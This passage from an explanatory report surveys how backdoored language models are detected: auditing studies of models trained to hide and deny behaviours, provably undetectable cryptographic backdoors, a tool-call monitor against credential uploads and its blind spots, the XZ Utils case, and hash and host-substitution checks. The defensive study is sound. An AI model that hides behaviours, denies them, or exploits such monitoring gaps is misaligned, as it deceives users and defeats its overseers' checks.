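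Someone who can only talk to a model has less information for detecting a backdoor. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with reference answers and reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives. But the test used only one backdoored model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on others.

However, having the weights doesn't guarantee a better search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained the models to deny them. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model. When it could only converse with the model, one of its guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool had another model write many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, which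 raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal numbers did worse than this tool, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

These behaviours often showed up in normal conversation, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably be harder to find. When models had been trained most thoroughly to hide their behaviour, the best tool still worked 82.6% of the time on those that had learned it from documents describing it, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared on those that had learned it from example conversations. Customers of a closed model may not be able to use this tool, since many services accept only conversations.

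### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptography to prove that better detectors can't close the gap completely. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest developer can build such a check into any model, so that the model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. Testers without the key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

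Someone with the weights might notice the added check. The paper's stronger result is a backdoor that even they could not detect, in certain simple models that start with a large set of random numbers and learn only how to combine them. The developer uses the agreed data and training program but secretly chooses "random" numbers that contain a pattern. An inspector with the weights and all the training data would find nothing, because telling these numbers from honest random ones would mean solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

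The stronger proof covers these simple models, not today's language models. It rules out a detector that works on every possible model, but it doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. Zingg and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a program wrapped around a model can remove some backdoors without detecting them first.

Another weakness of an agent's backdoor is that it has to act through the surrounding program. Whatever is hidden in the weights, the login details leave the computer only if that program carries out the upload. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small, fast model flags suspicious calls, and a larger one uses the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, or about 17 a day for an agent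 that makes 1,000 such calls daily.

The monitor needs no access to the weights, so it works with closed models too. But every malicious call in the test was the same upload, and a monitor would have much more trouble catching a coding agent that writes insecure code as part of its normal work. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poisoned web pages could plant a backdoor that subtle.

### What happened with XZ Utils

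Open-source software has faced a similar threat. In March 2024, a developer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. It interfered with the program that handles remote logins. 404 Media's *The Xz Backdoor Highlights the Vulnerability of Open Source Software* reported that a trusted maintainer of the project appeared to have planted it. Openness made this possible, since volunteers run many such projects and contributors can earn trust over time.

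Openness also helped expose the XZ backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes how he found it. He wasn't a security researcher, but he noticed that failed logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and traced the extra time to XZ's code. He then compared the project's release files with its public source. The release files contained an extra line that started a disguised script, which unpacked the rest of the backdoor from files that looked like test data. Freund could decode the script and read what it did. Florian Weimer extracted the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a program that checks whether a computer is likely to be affected. Most Linux versions hadn't yet adopted the compromised releases.

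Some of these steps would also work for an open-weight model. A deployer might notice strange behaviour, such as an unexplained upload in an agent's log, and share the trigger with researchers who have the same weights, who could then trace what happens inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this for known triggers that made models switch languages, and found internal signals that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Blocking some of these signals suppressed the switching, though the signals that distinguished triggered prompts didn't always control the behaviour.

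Freund's comparison of the release with its source has no practical equivalent for model weights, because retraining a large model is too expensive and wouldn't reproduce the same weights anyway. No one can decode a set of weights and read its instructions as he read the script. The slowdown that first alerted him might be missing too. A model does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not it has a backdoor, so checking for a trigger wouldn't slow it down.

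Linux users could also go back to an earlier version of XZ. Someone who deploys a poisoned model can likewise switch to an older one, but if the poisoned data came from the web, the older model may have been trained on the same pages.

### What each user can check

Anyone who downloads a model can compute its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, the file is an authentic copy. The user has to get the developer's hash from a source they trust, since a fake download page can show a hash that matches its fake file.

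A matching hash doesn't show that the model is harmless. If the developer planted a backdoor, or unknowingly introduced one by training on poisoned web pages, every authentic copy has the backdoor and the correct hash. The check also fails for compressed copies, because compression changes the weights and therefore the hash. A deployer can avoid this problem by checking the original before compressing it themselves, or by using a compressed version for which the developer published a separate hash.

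Customers of a hosting company don't have the model file. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may switch models unintentionally as well as to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) studied hosts that substitute another model for only some requests, which no single answer would reveal. Honest hosts' answers can also look unusual because their settings differ, so the method looks for individual answers that would be surprising from the advertised model under any reasonable setting. *API-TAIL* tested it on 143,955 responses from real services, using open models. Calculating how surprising an answer is requires the advertised model's probabilities, which anyone can get for an open model by running it.

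Customers of a closed model have no such original. They can repeat benchmarks and watch for changes in behaviour, but the developer could switch to a different model at any time. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking the reasoning summaries that some services show for signs of a switch. This might help identify the model, but it wouldn't show whether it has a backdoor.

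| User | Can check | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the original weights | That the copy is authentic, and whether scanners find anything | That the developer's original is harmless |
| Downloads someone else's altered or compressed copy | Whether scanners find anything | The developer and whoever made the copy |
| Rents an open model | Whether the host's answers fit the original | The developer, and the host for any switch too small to notice |
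| Uses a closed model | How the service behaves | Which model is answering, and that it is harmless |

All four can also monitor their agent's tool calls.

### Suspicions about Chinese models

Many warnings about Chinese open-weight models don't distinguish between a model that is easy to hijack and one with a planted backdoor. The US government tests covered earlier showed that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, but not that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor. Careless training would be enough to explain the results.

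None of the studies in this section found a backdoor planted by a Chinese developer. Although several involve Alibaba's Qwen, Pallakonda and colleagues added the backdoor to its models themselves, and Hu and colleagues used only Qwen's design and trained their own weights from scratch. But the lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, and Qwen3 VL 235B has 235 billion.

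Using a Chinese company's service is also different from running its weights. A service receives whatever its customers send. Weights are only numbers and can't send data on their own, so Airbnb's copy of Qwen on American servers could leak data to an outsider only if the surrounding program allowed it. A deployer worried about this can block connections to unknown servers, a sensible precaution with an American model too.

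Open weights would make it easier to test an accusation that a model has a backdoor. If someone claimed that a phrase made Kimi K3 leak passwords, anyone with enough computing power could download the model, check its hash and try the phrase. The developer of a closed model could change it before outsiders could test it.

Confirming that the phrase worked wouldn't prove who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues point out that a third party could have poisoned the data before the developer collected it. Reese and colleagues add that models sometimes learn trigger-like shortcuts by accident, and attackers can exploit those too. To show that a developer put the backdoor there on purpose, an accuser would need other evidence, such as internal records or the poisoned training examples.
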